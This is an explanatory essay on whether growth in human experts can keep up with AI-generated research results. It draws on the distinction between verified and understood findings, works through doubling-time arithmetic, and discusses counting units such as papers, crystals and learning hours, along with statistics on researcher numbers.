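# Growth in Human Experts and Growth in Machine-Produced Knowledge

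## Experts, machine output and the share that people understand

Scientific knowledge depends on experts, people with enough training to explain, criticize and extend research results in their field. Training an expert takes decades, counting from the first day of school, and the number of experts in the world grows by a few percent a year. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also produce research results. Their output can grow with the supply of computing power, and a company with one capable system can run many copies of it, so some estimates put the growth of machine research output at several-fold a year.

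Nobody can understand all of science, so scientists have long divided the work. A cardiologist need not understand plate tectonics as long as geologists do. That arrangement comes under strain if many results arrive that no specialist understands. Enough specialists, each taking a small part, might still keep the understood share of knowledge from shrinking. Whether they can is largely a matter of arithmetic, but some terms need defining first.

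### Verified results and understood results

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers spread out along the number line. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof probably contains more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

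By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the proof had passed several independent checking programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves exactly the statement that experts had vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. No one had yet explained the new ideas in the proof, and the communities said they looked forward to work that would. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written-out version would run to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge did not think he could produce anything readable.

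Mathematicians could therefore rely on the theorem, though none of them could explain it. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish these two conditions in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They call a finding *verified* when someone has checked its correctness by a method the community accepts, such as the researchers' own validation, an independent replication or a computer-checked proof. They call it *understood* when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

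Verifying a result does not guarantee that it is true. A successful replication shows that a result is robust, and a computer-checked proof shows that a formal statement follows, provided that the statement matches what people meant and the checker works. Understanding a result takes more than reading it. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limits), critical assessment (they can challenge the result and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (the community keeps the skills to do such work without depending wholly on one AI system). Reading Alpöge's code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 working days, and a reader who confirmed every step might still not know why the hypothesis holds.

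The gap between the two existed before AI, and it also occurs outside mathematics. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would let society use such treatments. They ask only that the scientific record mark them as verified but not yet understood, because understanding, among other things, allows people to notice and correct failures.

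Counting understood results requires deciding how many people must understand a result before the community can be said to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni's definition leaves out this number, which is called *redundancy*. One person is a fragile minimum, because she may retire and nobody else is in a position to contest her account of the result. Redundancy counts only people, so an AI system that grasped a result would not raise it. Heidari and Mohseni also exclude understanding that stays inside a machine, because human inquirers do not hold it and cannot pass it on.

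The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so a result that only machines have checked has no proof. If only understood results were counted, the understood share would be 100 percent by definition, and results that had been checked but not explained would need another name. Keeping "verified" and "understood" separate lets us measure those results.

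### Flow and stock

The understood share is the number of understood results divided by the number of verified results. It can be measured as a *flow*, which is the fraction of results verified in a given year that enough people come to understand, or as a *stock*, which covers all results verified to date.

The flow share and the stock share can differ widely in the same year. Suppose a field has 10,000 verified results, all of them understood. Over the next year it adds 1,000 more, and experts understand 500 of those. The flow share is 50 percent, while the stock share is 10,500 out of 11,000, or about 95 percent. Someone who looked only at the stock share would conclude that little had happened.

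The stock share can also fall as experts retire and die. Heidari and Mohseni stress that understanding lasts only if each generation of researchers acquires it afresh. Once the last person who could explain an archived result is gone, the result is no longer understood, even though it remains verified. Experts therefore spend part of their time relearning what their teachers knew. The simple calculations below ignore this, so they overstate the stock share.

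### Growth rates and doubling times

Heidari and Mohseni make the central claim that the share of verified findings people understand will fall if AI output outgrows the human capacity to absorb it. They don't quantify this claim, which would require comparing AI output with that capacity as the two grow at different rates.

Something that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large after *t* years. Its *doubling time*, the number of years it takes to become twice as large, is

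doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough. A profession that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, which is most of a career. At 25 percent the doubling time is about three years, at 100 percent it is one year, and a quantity that triples every year doubles in under eight months.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, cites a Stanford University report that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. At that pace, the number would double roughly every three years. The figure counts papers related to AI, so it does not measure how many results machines produced or how many of those results anyone verified.

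### A small example

Imagine a field with 100 experts. Each can come to understand 10 new results in a year of full-time effort, a figure known as the *absorption rate*. Together they can do 1,000 such pieces of learning a year. If the redundancy is two, every result uses up two of them, and so

capacity = experts × absorption rate ÷ redundancy = 100 × 10 ÷ 2 = 500 results a year.

If machines and people together produce 400 verified results in a year, the experts can cover them all and have room left for 100 older ones. If the output is 1,000, they can cover half, so the flow share is 50 percent. Requiring only one expert per result would bring the share back to 100 percent, but a result could then lose its only expert when that person changed jobs. The example assumes that the experts divide the results perfectly and spend no time coordinating. A full formula would subtract the time they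 spend on coordination and add the capacity they gain from better textbooks.

Now suppose the number of experts grows by 3 percent a year, the absorption rate stays at 10, and output starts at 400 and doubles every year. At the end of year 0, the field has 10,000 verified results, all of them understood, and nobody forgets anything.

| Year | Results experts can absorb | New verified results | Understood share (flow) | Understood share (stock) |
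|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 515 | 800 | 64% | 97% |
| 2 | 530 | 1,600 | 33% | 89% |
| 3 | 546 | 3,200 | 17% | 74% |
| 5 | 580 | 12,800 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 10 | 672 | 409,600 | 0.16% | 1.9% |

In this imaginary field, the number of results that people understand rises every year, from 10,000 to about 15,900 over the decade. The share they understand still falls sharply, because the number of verified results passes 800,000. Readers can easily mistake a falling share for a decline in human understanding.

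The example also qualifies Heidari and Mohseni's sentence. As long as experts have spare capacity, the flow share stays at 100 percent, even if output grows faster. The share starts to fall only after output exceeds capacity. From then on, it is multiplied each year by a constant factor, the growth factor of capacity divided by the growth factor of output. Here that is 1.03 ÷ 2, or 0.515, so the flow share falls by nearly half every year.

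The starting numbers affect when the share begins to fall, but not how fast it falls. If an invention permanently let every expert absorb ten times as many results, this *one-off multiplier* would delay the fall by about three and a half years, after which the share would shrink as fast as before. The share would also fall if output grew more slowly than doubling every year. With output growing by 10 percent a year and experts by 3 percent, the flow share would halve about every ten and a half years once capacity was full. It would hold steady only if the two rates were equal.

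### The argument in five premises

The case for a shrinking share can be set out as follows.

1. The human capacity to understand results is the number of experts times what each can absorb (divided by the redundancy, if more than one person must understand each result).
2. The number of experts grows slowly and has a ceiling.
3. Machine output of verified results grows much faster.
4. Specialization and coordination among experts cannot close the gap.
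5. Compression, which means restating a body of results so that it takes less time to learn, cannot close it either.

Therefore the share of verified results that people understand shrinks.

The list does not rule out that experts might come to absorb results faster by some means other than compression, such as an AI tutor. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. The conclusion therefore also requires that such gains be one-off multipliers, or at least that they grow more slowly than machine output. With that premise added, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. There are grounds for disputing each of the premises.

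Hardly anyone denies that human capacity is limited. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that no scientist can read more than a small fraction of the relevant literature in a lifetime, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that judging AI-generated work can demand more expertise and attention than a researcher has, especially outside their own field. The doubtful part of premise 1 is the multiplication, which treats results as units of equal size and understanding as something a person either has or lacks, whereas Heidari and Mohseni themselves call understanding a matter of degree. The ceiling on the number of experts depends on how many people could do such work if they were educated and paid for it, and today's headcount is a poor guide to that.

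In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that if AI tools can soon handle a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics, verified proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them. He points to a public database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which already held dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. No expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of these, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to do so.

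Skeptics object to extrapolating from the volume of output. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's argument that publications have multiplied by orders of magnitude over a century while measures of breakthrough and disruption stayed flat. If machine output follows the same pattern, much of its growth may consist of results that nobody needs to understand.

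The oldest rival to the argument appeals to the division of labor. Philosophers of science hold that a group can understand something even when no single member grasps all of it, because the members' partial grasps fit together. Heidari and Mohseni agree, provided the grasp is spread over actual people, since a group in which no member needs to grasp anything understands nothing. Premise 4 depends on how thinly a community can spread that grasp and how much of the specialists' time goes into fitting the parts together.

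Opinion is more evenly divided on compression. Tao says the last step in digesting a result, when mathematicians find its right proof and absorb it into the textbooks, is the slowest and the hardest to speed up with AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge has said he bets most of the proof's length is unnecessary.

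## How to count knowledge

The understood share is one count divided by another, so it depends on what one counts. In November 2023 the AI company Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. Counting papers would have added only one to that year's total, because the whole list came out with a single article in *Nature*. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called the list equivalent to "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

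The table compares eight possible units.

| Unit | What it measures | How to inflate it | Does it suit people and machines equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Acts of publication | Split one finding into several papers | No. A machine can put a million results in one paper |
| Theorems | Proved statements | Prove trivial variants | Yes, but only in mathematics |
| Lines of formal proof | Length of a text that a computer can check | Write long-winded code | Poorly. Few people write proofs this way |
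| Tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) | Text that a model reads or writes | Repeat, ramble, retry | No. Human thought leaves no token count |
| Bits | Information, in the sense of unpredictability | Add random data | Yes, but noise scores highest |
| Citation-weighted results | Influence on later work | Cite yourself and your friends | Only while machines do little of the citing |
| Distinct concepts | Variety of ideas | Rename old ideas or draw finer distinctions | Yes, once someone fixes what counts as the same idea |
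| Learning hours | Time a trained person needs to understand the material | Write obscurely | Yes, because it measures the reader |

Researchers who study science often count papers because databases list them. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), for instance, uses the number of new papers and patents as a proxy for new knowledge. The proxy is tolerable as long as a paper takes months of work, and it gets worse as papers become easier to write.

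Lines of formal proof are an even worse measure of knowledge. Five days after the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version came out, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with computer checks. By line count, the first version held over 200 times as much knowledge of the same theorem. Tokens measure effort, since a model that tries a thousand wrong proofs before it finds a right one has used most of its tokens on failures. This matters when forecasters convert tokens into equivalent numbers of human workers.

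A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A page of random digits holds more bits than a page of a physics textbook because a reader can partly guess the textbook's next word. Measuring knowledge requires counting only the information that is coherent in some way, and one research group has tried to do that for nearly all of science.

### The case for linear growth

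Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, examined 213 million papers published between 1800 and 2020 and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. They treated each collection as a network in which every citation links a newer work to an older one. The number of papers grew exponentially, but their measure of knowledge, the knowledge quantification index, grew roughly linearly, both for science as a whole and within its 19 major disciplines.

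The index treats a paper as a belief and a citation as an inheritance from an older belief. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Give every paper a *volume*. This is the number of papers that cite it, plus a share of those papers' own volumes. A citing paper with ten references passes a tenth of its volume to each.
2. Work out each paper's contribution. For a paper that cites only one other, this is −(*V* ÷ *W*) × log₂(*V* ÷ *P*), where *V* is the paper's volume, *P* is the volume of the paper it cites and *W* is the volume of the whole network. A paper with several references gets one such term for each, with its volume divided among them.
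3. Add up the contributions.

The result, in bits, is the uncertainty in the citation data when one ignores how the papers are connected, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the structure. A paper that nobody cites has no volume and adds nothing. About 9 percent of the papers account for 91 percent of the total.

Because this index is logarithmic, a straight line in it may not mean slow growth. Suppose each paper in a literature cites one earlier paper and is cited by two later ones, except for the newest generation, which has not been cited yet. With 1,023 papers, the formula gives about 7.6 bits, and with 1,048,575 it gives about 17.6. A thousandfold increase in papers adds ten bits, or one bit per doubling, so a literature that doubled every 15 years would produce a straight line whatever its papers contained.

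Real papers cite dozens of predecessors, so the example does not prove that the logarithm produces the whole effect. Some evidence suggests it doesn't. Patents multiplied more slowly than papers and still gave a straight line. The index for a field also often changed slope without any unusual change in its paper count, typically when a highly disruptive paper appeared. Still, we cannot tell from a straight line alone whether knowledge grew slowly or a literature grew fast while keeping the same structure.

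Kang and colleagues ran a second test that does not use the index. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from formulation to proof. I would not put much weight on this result.

The list leaves out conjectures that are still open or turned out to be false. If mathematicians proved twice as many conjectures every decade but each one still took 40 years, the test would detect no change.

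Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who studies networks and was not involved in the study, called the finding "surprising" in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) and thought a near-linear polynomial more likely. Kang and colleagues concede that the index is not yet widely accepted and does not account for the papers' content. An earlier study with the same index, *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (2021), ranked psychology surprisingly high for a field with few papers. In support of the finding, *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) used Wikipedia instead of citation networks and also found nearly linear growth after a fast early phase.

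### Counting concepts

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted ideas more directly. She took the titles of about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine and cut them into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy". She drew samples of 10,000 phrases (from roughly 3,000 articles) from each period and counted how many different phrases each sample contained. Because the samples are all the same size, publishing more articles does not by itself raise a field's count.

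Publication volume rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold over the periods Milojević studied, while the number of distinct phrases per sample rose only by a factor of a few. The two sometimes moved independently. American physics journals published about a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, yet the range of topics did not shrink, and it grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers stayed flat. The method is also sensitive enough to reveal database errors. Milojević traced a spike in astronomy for 1963 to 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that a database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

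However, she measured the breadth of a sample, not the stock of ideas. A sample of 10,000 phrases can contain at most 10,000 different ones, so the count could rise a thousandfold only if it started at ten or fewer. A field that went a thousand times deeper into the same topics might score no higher. Her result is good evidence that papers multiply faster than topics, but weaker evidence about how fast knowledge grows.

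### Eight hundred years of crystals

Counting concepts also requires a rule for when two things are the same, and the count of GNoME's crystals depends heavily on that rule. GNoME is a neural network that predicts how much energy a proposed crystal contains. A standard physics calculation then checks the promising candidates. A crystal counts as stable if it would not break down into other compounds with lower total energy.

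The figure of 800 years is rounded from 786, which is 2.2 million divided by 2,800. Computational searches had found 28,000 stable materials in the previous decade, or 2,800 a year, and a Financial Times report on Today in the Markets confirms that DeepMind used this rate. But the 2.2 million were stable only in comparison with previously known compounds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 381,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. The earlier 28,000 had passed that kind of test, so it is fairer to divide 381,000 by 2,800, which gives 136 years.

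Chemists objected to the list of crystals as well as the division. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) picked ten of the stable entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for every one. Many entries put similar metals, such as two rare earths, in separate fixed positions, but in a real sample the atoms would probably mix. Without that artificial order, an apparently new crystal is often a variant of a known one. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method was promising and its chemical compositions credible, but they called the output a list of proposed compounds because nobody had shown that any of them did anything useful.

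Later work mostly strengthened the criticism. The 2025 Nature feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* reported an estimate that 80 to 84 percent of the stable structures would be disordered in reality. That would leave 61,000 to 76,000 ordered ones, or 22 to 27 years' worth at the old rate, although the older computed materials might need a similar discount. The news article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025) describes a search by the mathematician Vitaliy Kurlin and his colleagues, who found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates and estimated that over a tenth of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing crystals. The near duplicates affect the total more than the exact ones, which hardly change it, and critics have called for a retraction.

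DeepMind replied that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds and that the list had helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the lead authors, accepted that many of the structures would turn out to be disordered, and described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. That is a reasonable defense of the tool, but it means abandoning the claim that each entry is a piece of knowledge. In the terms used here, most of the entries are predictions, and they would become verified results only after someone made the materials.

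Researchers can still dispute how many compounds are new after a laboratory has made them. A robotic laboratory that worked with DeepMind reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Critics who reexamined the data said that none were new, and the laboratory later corrected its count to 36 out of 57, counting partly disordered versions as successes. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount this dispute and describe their own attempt to make 34 compounds that other databases listed as stable or nearly so. Most did not form as predicted, and four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before.

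The choice of rule can change a count by orders of magnitude. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) describes a matching method that would merge 126,578 distinct frameworks of zeolites, a class of porous minerals, into 281. Microsoft's researchers changed their rule after the disputes over disorder. Their new test, described on the company's *MatterGen* page, treats two ordered structures as the same if both approximate one disordered material.

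### One set of data, two shares

The unit of counting can reverse a trend, as the history of crystals made by people shows. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) sorted 167,500 crystals from the main database of experimentally determined structures into families with similar arrangements of atoms. The share of new entries that opened a new family fell from 40.2 percent in the 1930s to 2.6 percent in the 2010s. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because the first crystals in any collection are likely to be the first of their kind.

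Suppose that each paper reports one crystal and that experts start with the papers that introduce new families. Between the two decades, the number of papers grows from 1,000 to 16,000 a year, and the number experts can study grows from 300 to 1,200 a year. These numbers are invented, but the percentages of new families are real.

| | 1930s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| New papers a year | 1,000 | 16,000 |
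| Papers that open a new family | 402 | 416 |
| Papers experts can study | 300 | 1,200 |
| Understood share, counted in papers | 30% | 7.5% |
| Understood share, counted in new families | 75% | 100% |

The share falls by three quarters if we count papers but rises to 100 percent if we count families, even though the experts and the papers are the same.

The more optimistic figure depends on experts knowing which papers to pick. If they chose at random, they would reach only 7.5 percent of the papers that opened new families in the 2010s. Counting families also misses discoveries of new properties in known structures. Nguyen and colleagues found no trace of the boom in two-dimensional materials after 2010, because the bulk crystals involved were already in the database.

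It is also unclear whether machine output repeats itself as much as human output does. Merchant and colleagues sorted GNoME's stable crystals into 45,500 new structural types, more than five times the 8,000 in the leading database of computed materials. Cheetham and Seshadri would expect many of those types to disappear once similar atoms mixed. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that GNoME repeats known structures less than experimenters do. Only 36 percent of a public sample of its structures fell within families known by 2010, compared with 61 percent of the crystals that experimenters later reported. Distance from known families may mean that a crystal is original or that it is hard to make.

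### Why learning hours suit the question

The original question compares the supply of new results with people's capacity to understand them. Hours are the best unit because they can measure both the time experts have for study and the time results take to learn. A result's *learning hours* are the hours a person with a stated training needs before being able to explain, criticize and build on it. If experts have 1,800 hours a year for study and an average result takes 180, the absorption rate is 10 results a year, as in the earlier example.

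The unit also avoids treating all results as equally large. If 900 of 1,000 new results take two hours each to learn and the other 100 take 400 hours each, learning everything once takes 41,800 hours. Experts with 21,800 hours who start with the easy results can learn all 900 of those and 50 of the hard ones. They then understand 95 percent of the results but have done only 52 percent of the learning, and half of the hard results remain unexplained.

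Duplicates and padding add little to a count based on learning time, because a second copy of a familiar crystal takes almost no time to learn. If a chemist needed one minute to recognize each of GNoME's 381,000 stable entries as a variant of something familiar, the list would take about three and a half working years. At ten hours per entry, it would take more than 2,100 working years. In effect, the chemists and DeepMind disagreed about where the list falls between such figures. The calculation is the same whether a person or a machine produced the list.

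Learning hours also have drawbacks. They depend on what the learner already knows. Learning two related results together usually takes less time than learning them separately, so the hours for each cannot simply be added together. Bad writing inflates the hours, which is a reason to use the clearest account available. A better textbook lowers them, so anyone comparing two years has to say which year's explanations the hours are based on. Learning hours also do not measure importance, since a dull result can take as long to learn as a profound one.

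Direct data are also scarce. Milojević remarks that graduate curricula and science textbooks have clearly not grown exponentially, but a degree has to fit into a few years, so a curriculum would stay about the same length even if knowledge grew exponentially. Anyone working with records therefore has to start from verified results, merge duplicates and trivial variants, and estimate how long the remainder would take to learn. A count of distinct concepts is a useful check on that estimate. Counts of papers, lines and tokens are better suited to measuring how much text people and machines produce.

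## How the number of researchers and papers has grown

No statistical agency counts experts in the sense used here. The nearest official figure is the number of researchers. Governments estimate it from surveys, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, adds up the national estimates into a world total. Under the definitions on Our World in Data, a researcher is a professional who works to create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manages such projects. Master's and doctoral students count if they do research.

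Agencies usually count researchers in *full-time equivalents*, the hours people spend on research and development divided by the normal working hours in a year. Two professors who each split their time equally between teaching and research count as one researcher. The unit suits a calculation of human capacity because it measures time, but it doesn't distinguish time in the laboratory from time spent studying other people's results. It also includes people who wouldn't be expected to explain a new theorem, such as an engineer who develops gearboxes for a car company, and excludes a retired physicist who still reads every paper in her field.

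### Eight million or twelve million

UNESCO counted 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013, 21 percent more than in 2007, according to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*. UNESCO (2021) reported that the number grew 13.7 percent between 2014 and 2018, to about 8.85 million. Both increases are a little over 3 percent a year, a rate that would double the number of researchers in about 22 years.

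Newer figures are higher. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the number of researchers at 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023, with a doubling time of 16 years. The number of researchers per million people rose from 1,141 to 1,486. Multiplying these rates by world population gives about 8.5 million researchers in 2015 and 12 million in 2023. Population growth accounts for about one percentage point of the annual increase, and the rest came from a larger share of people working in research.

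The totals of 8.85 million for 2018 and 12 million for 2023 come from different revisions of the data, so they should not be used together to calculate growth. Doing so would give a rate of over 6 percent a year, which neither series shows. If the newer series grew at a steady 4.4 percent a year, its 2018 total would be roughly 9.6 million.

The true number of researchers is even less certain than these revisions suggest. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) compared UNESCO's figures with a US survey that asks college graduates what they do at work. For the United States, the survey implied 5.65 million full-time equivalents in research and development, including support staff, while UNESCO had 2.16 million. Counting only people whose main activity is research and development, they extrapolated to 23 million full-time equivalents worldwide, compared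 with UNESCO's 14 million. Adding everyone for whom it is a secondary activity brought the headcount to 97 million.

That wide range has a limited effect on the argument. The growth rate determines how fast the understood share falls once capacity is full, and the official count still gives the right growth rate if it misses the same fraction of researchers every year. A change in coverage would distort the growth rate, though, and the official definition of research did become broader in 2015.

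### Where the growth came from

China had about 1.5 million researchers in 2013, based on its 19.1 percent share of UNESCO's total. It had 3.01 million in 2023, according to *R&D personnel* (2026), a compilation by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. If the world gained about 4.2 million researchers over that decade, China accounted for a little over a third of them. This estimate is rough because it combines the older and newer world totals. The UN's regional shares, which avoid that problem, imply that Eastern and South-Eastern Asia together accounted for about half of the world's growth in researchers between 2015 and 2023.

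Some reports give China a larger share, but their figures are for spending. UNESCO's 44 percent, for example, is China's share of the growth in research spending from 2014 to 2018.

| | Period | Total growth in researchers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2015–2023 | 41% | 4.4% |
| China | 2013–2023 | just over 100% | about 7% |
| South Korea | 2013–2023 | 52% | 4.3% |
| European Union | 2014–2024 | 47% | 3.9% |
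| United States | 2013–2022 | 38% | 3.7% |
| Japan | 2013–2023 | 6% | 0.6% |

Growth can also stall. The number of R&D personnel rose by only 0.3 percent in South Korea in 2023 and fell by 0.9 percent in Japan, according to the German research ministry (BMFTR) table *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*.

The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024. These figures imply that the share grew by 3.6 percent a year, but because they are rounded, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 4.9 percent. The share cannot rise forever, so this source of growth in the number of researchers must eventually run out.

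### Three and a half centuries of papers

Records of publications go back much further than surveys of researchers. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases of scientific literature, which start between 1665 (Dimensions) and 1900 (Web of Science) and all run to 2018. It used the other databases to statistically estimate the years before a database begins, so the early figures are less certain.

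The analysis used the cumulative number of publications, meaning everything published up to a given year. On a logarithmic scale, a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. A single line fitted to the whole period gave growth of 4.1 percent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years.

But one line fits the history poorly because growth sped up and slowed down, so Bornmann and his colleagues used *segmented regression*, which joins several straight lines and estimates from the data when the slope changes. Extra lines always improve the fit, so the method needs a penalty for adding them. With that penalty, four lines did about as well as five.

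| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Bornmann and his colleagues suggest that growth was slower from 1881 to 1952 because of two economic depressions and two world wars, during which governments kept much research secret, but they did not test these explanations. The estimated growth rate for recent decades depends on the database used. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, which used only Web of Science, found growth of just under 3 percent a year between 1980 and 2012.

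The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price pioneered this kind of measurement in the 1950s and 1960s. He described science as growing exponentially, and early studies estimated that the literature doubled about every 15 years, close to the modern figure for the postwar period. About 86 percent of all scientific publications appeared during the career of a scientist who retires today after 40 years, assuming their number grew by 5.08 percent a year throughout.

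Price also expected growth to level off, since the supply of people and money is finite. Bornmann and his colleagues tested this by fitting an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, but an unlimited exponential curve fit the literature as a whole better. The S-shaped curve fit slightly better in the physical and technical sciences, but there too the segmented lines fit far better than either curve.

Bornmann and his colleagues favor the explanation that the literature grew because there were more researchers, rather than because each of them wrote more. They cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. The number of papers bearing each scientist's name rose, but so did the number of coauthors. After adjusting for coauthorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly declined.

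Ayan and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing countries. After allowing for differences in spending, education and government, 1 percent more research personnel per person went with about 0.85 percent more publications. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if people were the main input.

### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have measured the output of research by its effect on the economy instead of by papers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

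economic growth = number of researchers × research productivity.

If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2 percent a year and it now takes 2,000 to do so, research productivity has halved. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth for the United States as a whole by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, since growth itself slowed by less than a factor of two.

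Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

These figures measure "effective" researchers rather than a headcount. Bloom and his colleagues divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of such workers the money could have hired. If a laboratory spends $10 million a year and these workers earn $100,000, it has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest on equipment. The method measures spending on people and equipment in the same unit, and dividing by wages keeps rising pay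 from looking like rising effort. For the US aggregate, the spending also includes the creation of software, books and movies.

This makes effective researchers a poor measure of human understanding. A company that spent the same $10 million on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained AI models, would also add 100 effective researchers without adding anyone who could explain the results. The 23-fold rise is therefore evidence about research effort, while the surveys of researchers better indicate how many people could follow the output.

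The economist Brad DeLong objected to using constant exponential growth as the benchmark. In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) responded to an earlier draft that put the increase in chip researchers at 25-fold. He pointed out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. He argued that needing 25 times as many researchers for that hardly shows that ideas have become harder to find. On his numbers, each researcher added over a million times as much density as before.

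Many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate, which would mean that a permanent research subsidy raises growth permanently. Bloom and his colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements because testing that assumption requires it, and because living standards are usually compared in percentages. But they call this a convenient definition and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

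Both sides can be right, because one measures improvement in percentages and the other in absolute amounts. A constant research workforce did not sustain constant growth in any of the main cases, which is still evidence against the growth models. But this does not mean that researchers discover less than they used to. Neither measure shows how long a discovery takes to learn. A technique that doubles a chip's density might be harder or easier to understand than its predecessor, whether the improvement is counted as 100 percent or as billions of transistors.

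### When people wrote the papers

Comparing the number of papers with the number of researchers is useful for judging what share of knowledge people understand. The literature has grown by about 5 percent a year since 1952, and the number of researchers has grown by 3 to 4.4 percent a year recently. These figures cover different periods, so the gap between them may not be real. If it is, the number of papers per researcher doubles every 40 to 110 years, which is slow enough for textbooks and better search tools to offset much of the increase.

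The two rates are similar because people wrote the papers. Suppose each of *N* researchers produces *p* papers a year, with joint papers divided among their authors. With an absorption rate of *a* and a redundancy of *r*,

capacity ÷ output = (*N* × *a* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*N* × *p*) = *a* ÷ (*r* × *p*).

Adding researchers adds papers and readers in the same proportion, so as a profession grows, its capacity to read papers grows as fast as the number it produces.

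If 100 researchers in a field write 200 papers a year and each researcher can study 20, every paper can have ten readers. When the field doubles, 200 researchers write 400 papers, and every paper can still have ten readers, but each researcher now covers 5 percent of the year's papers instead of 10 percent. The group can therefore keep up with the whole field even as each member knows a shrinking share of it, which is how specialization has coped with exponential growth so far.

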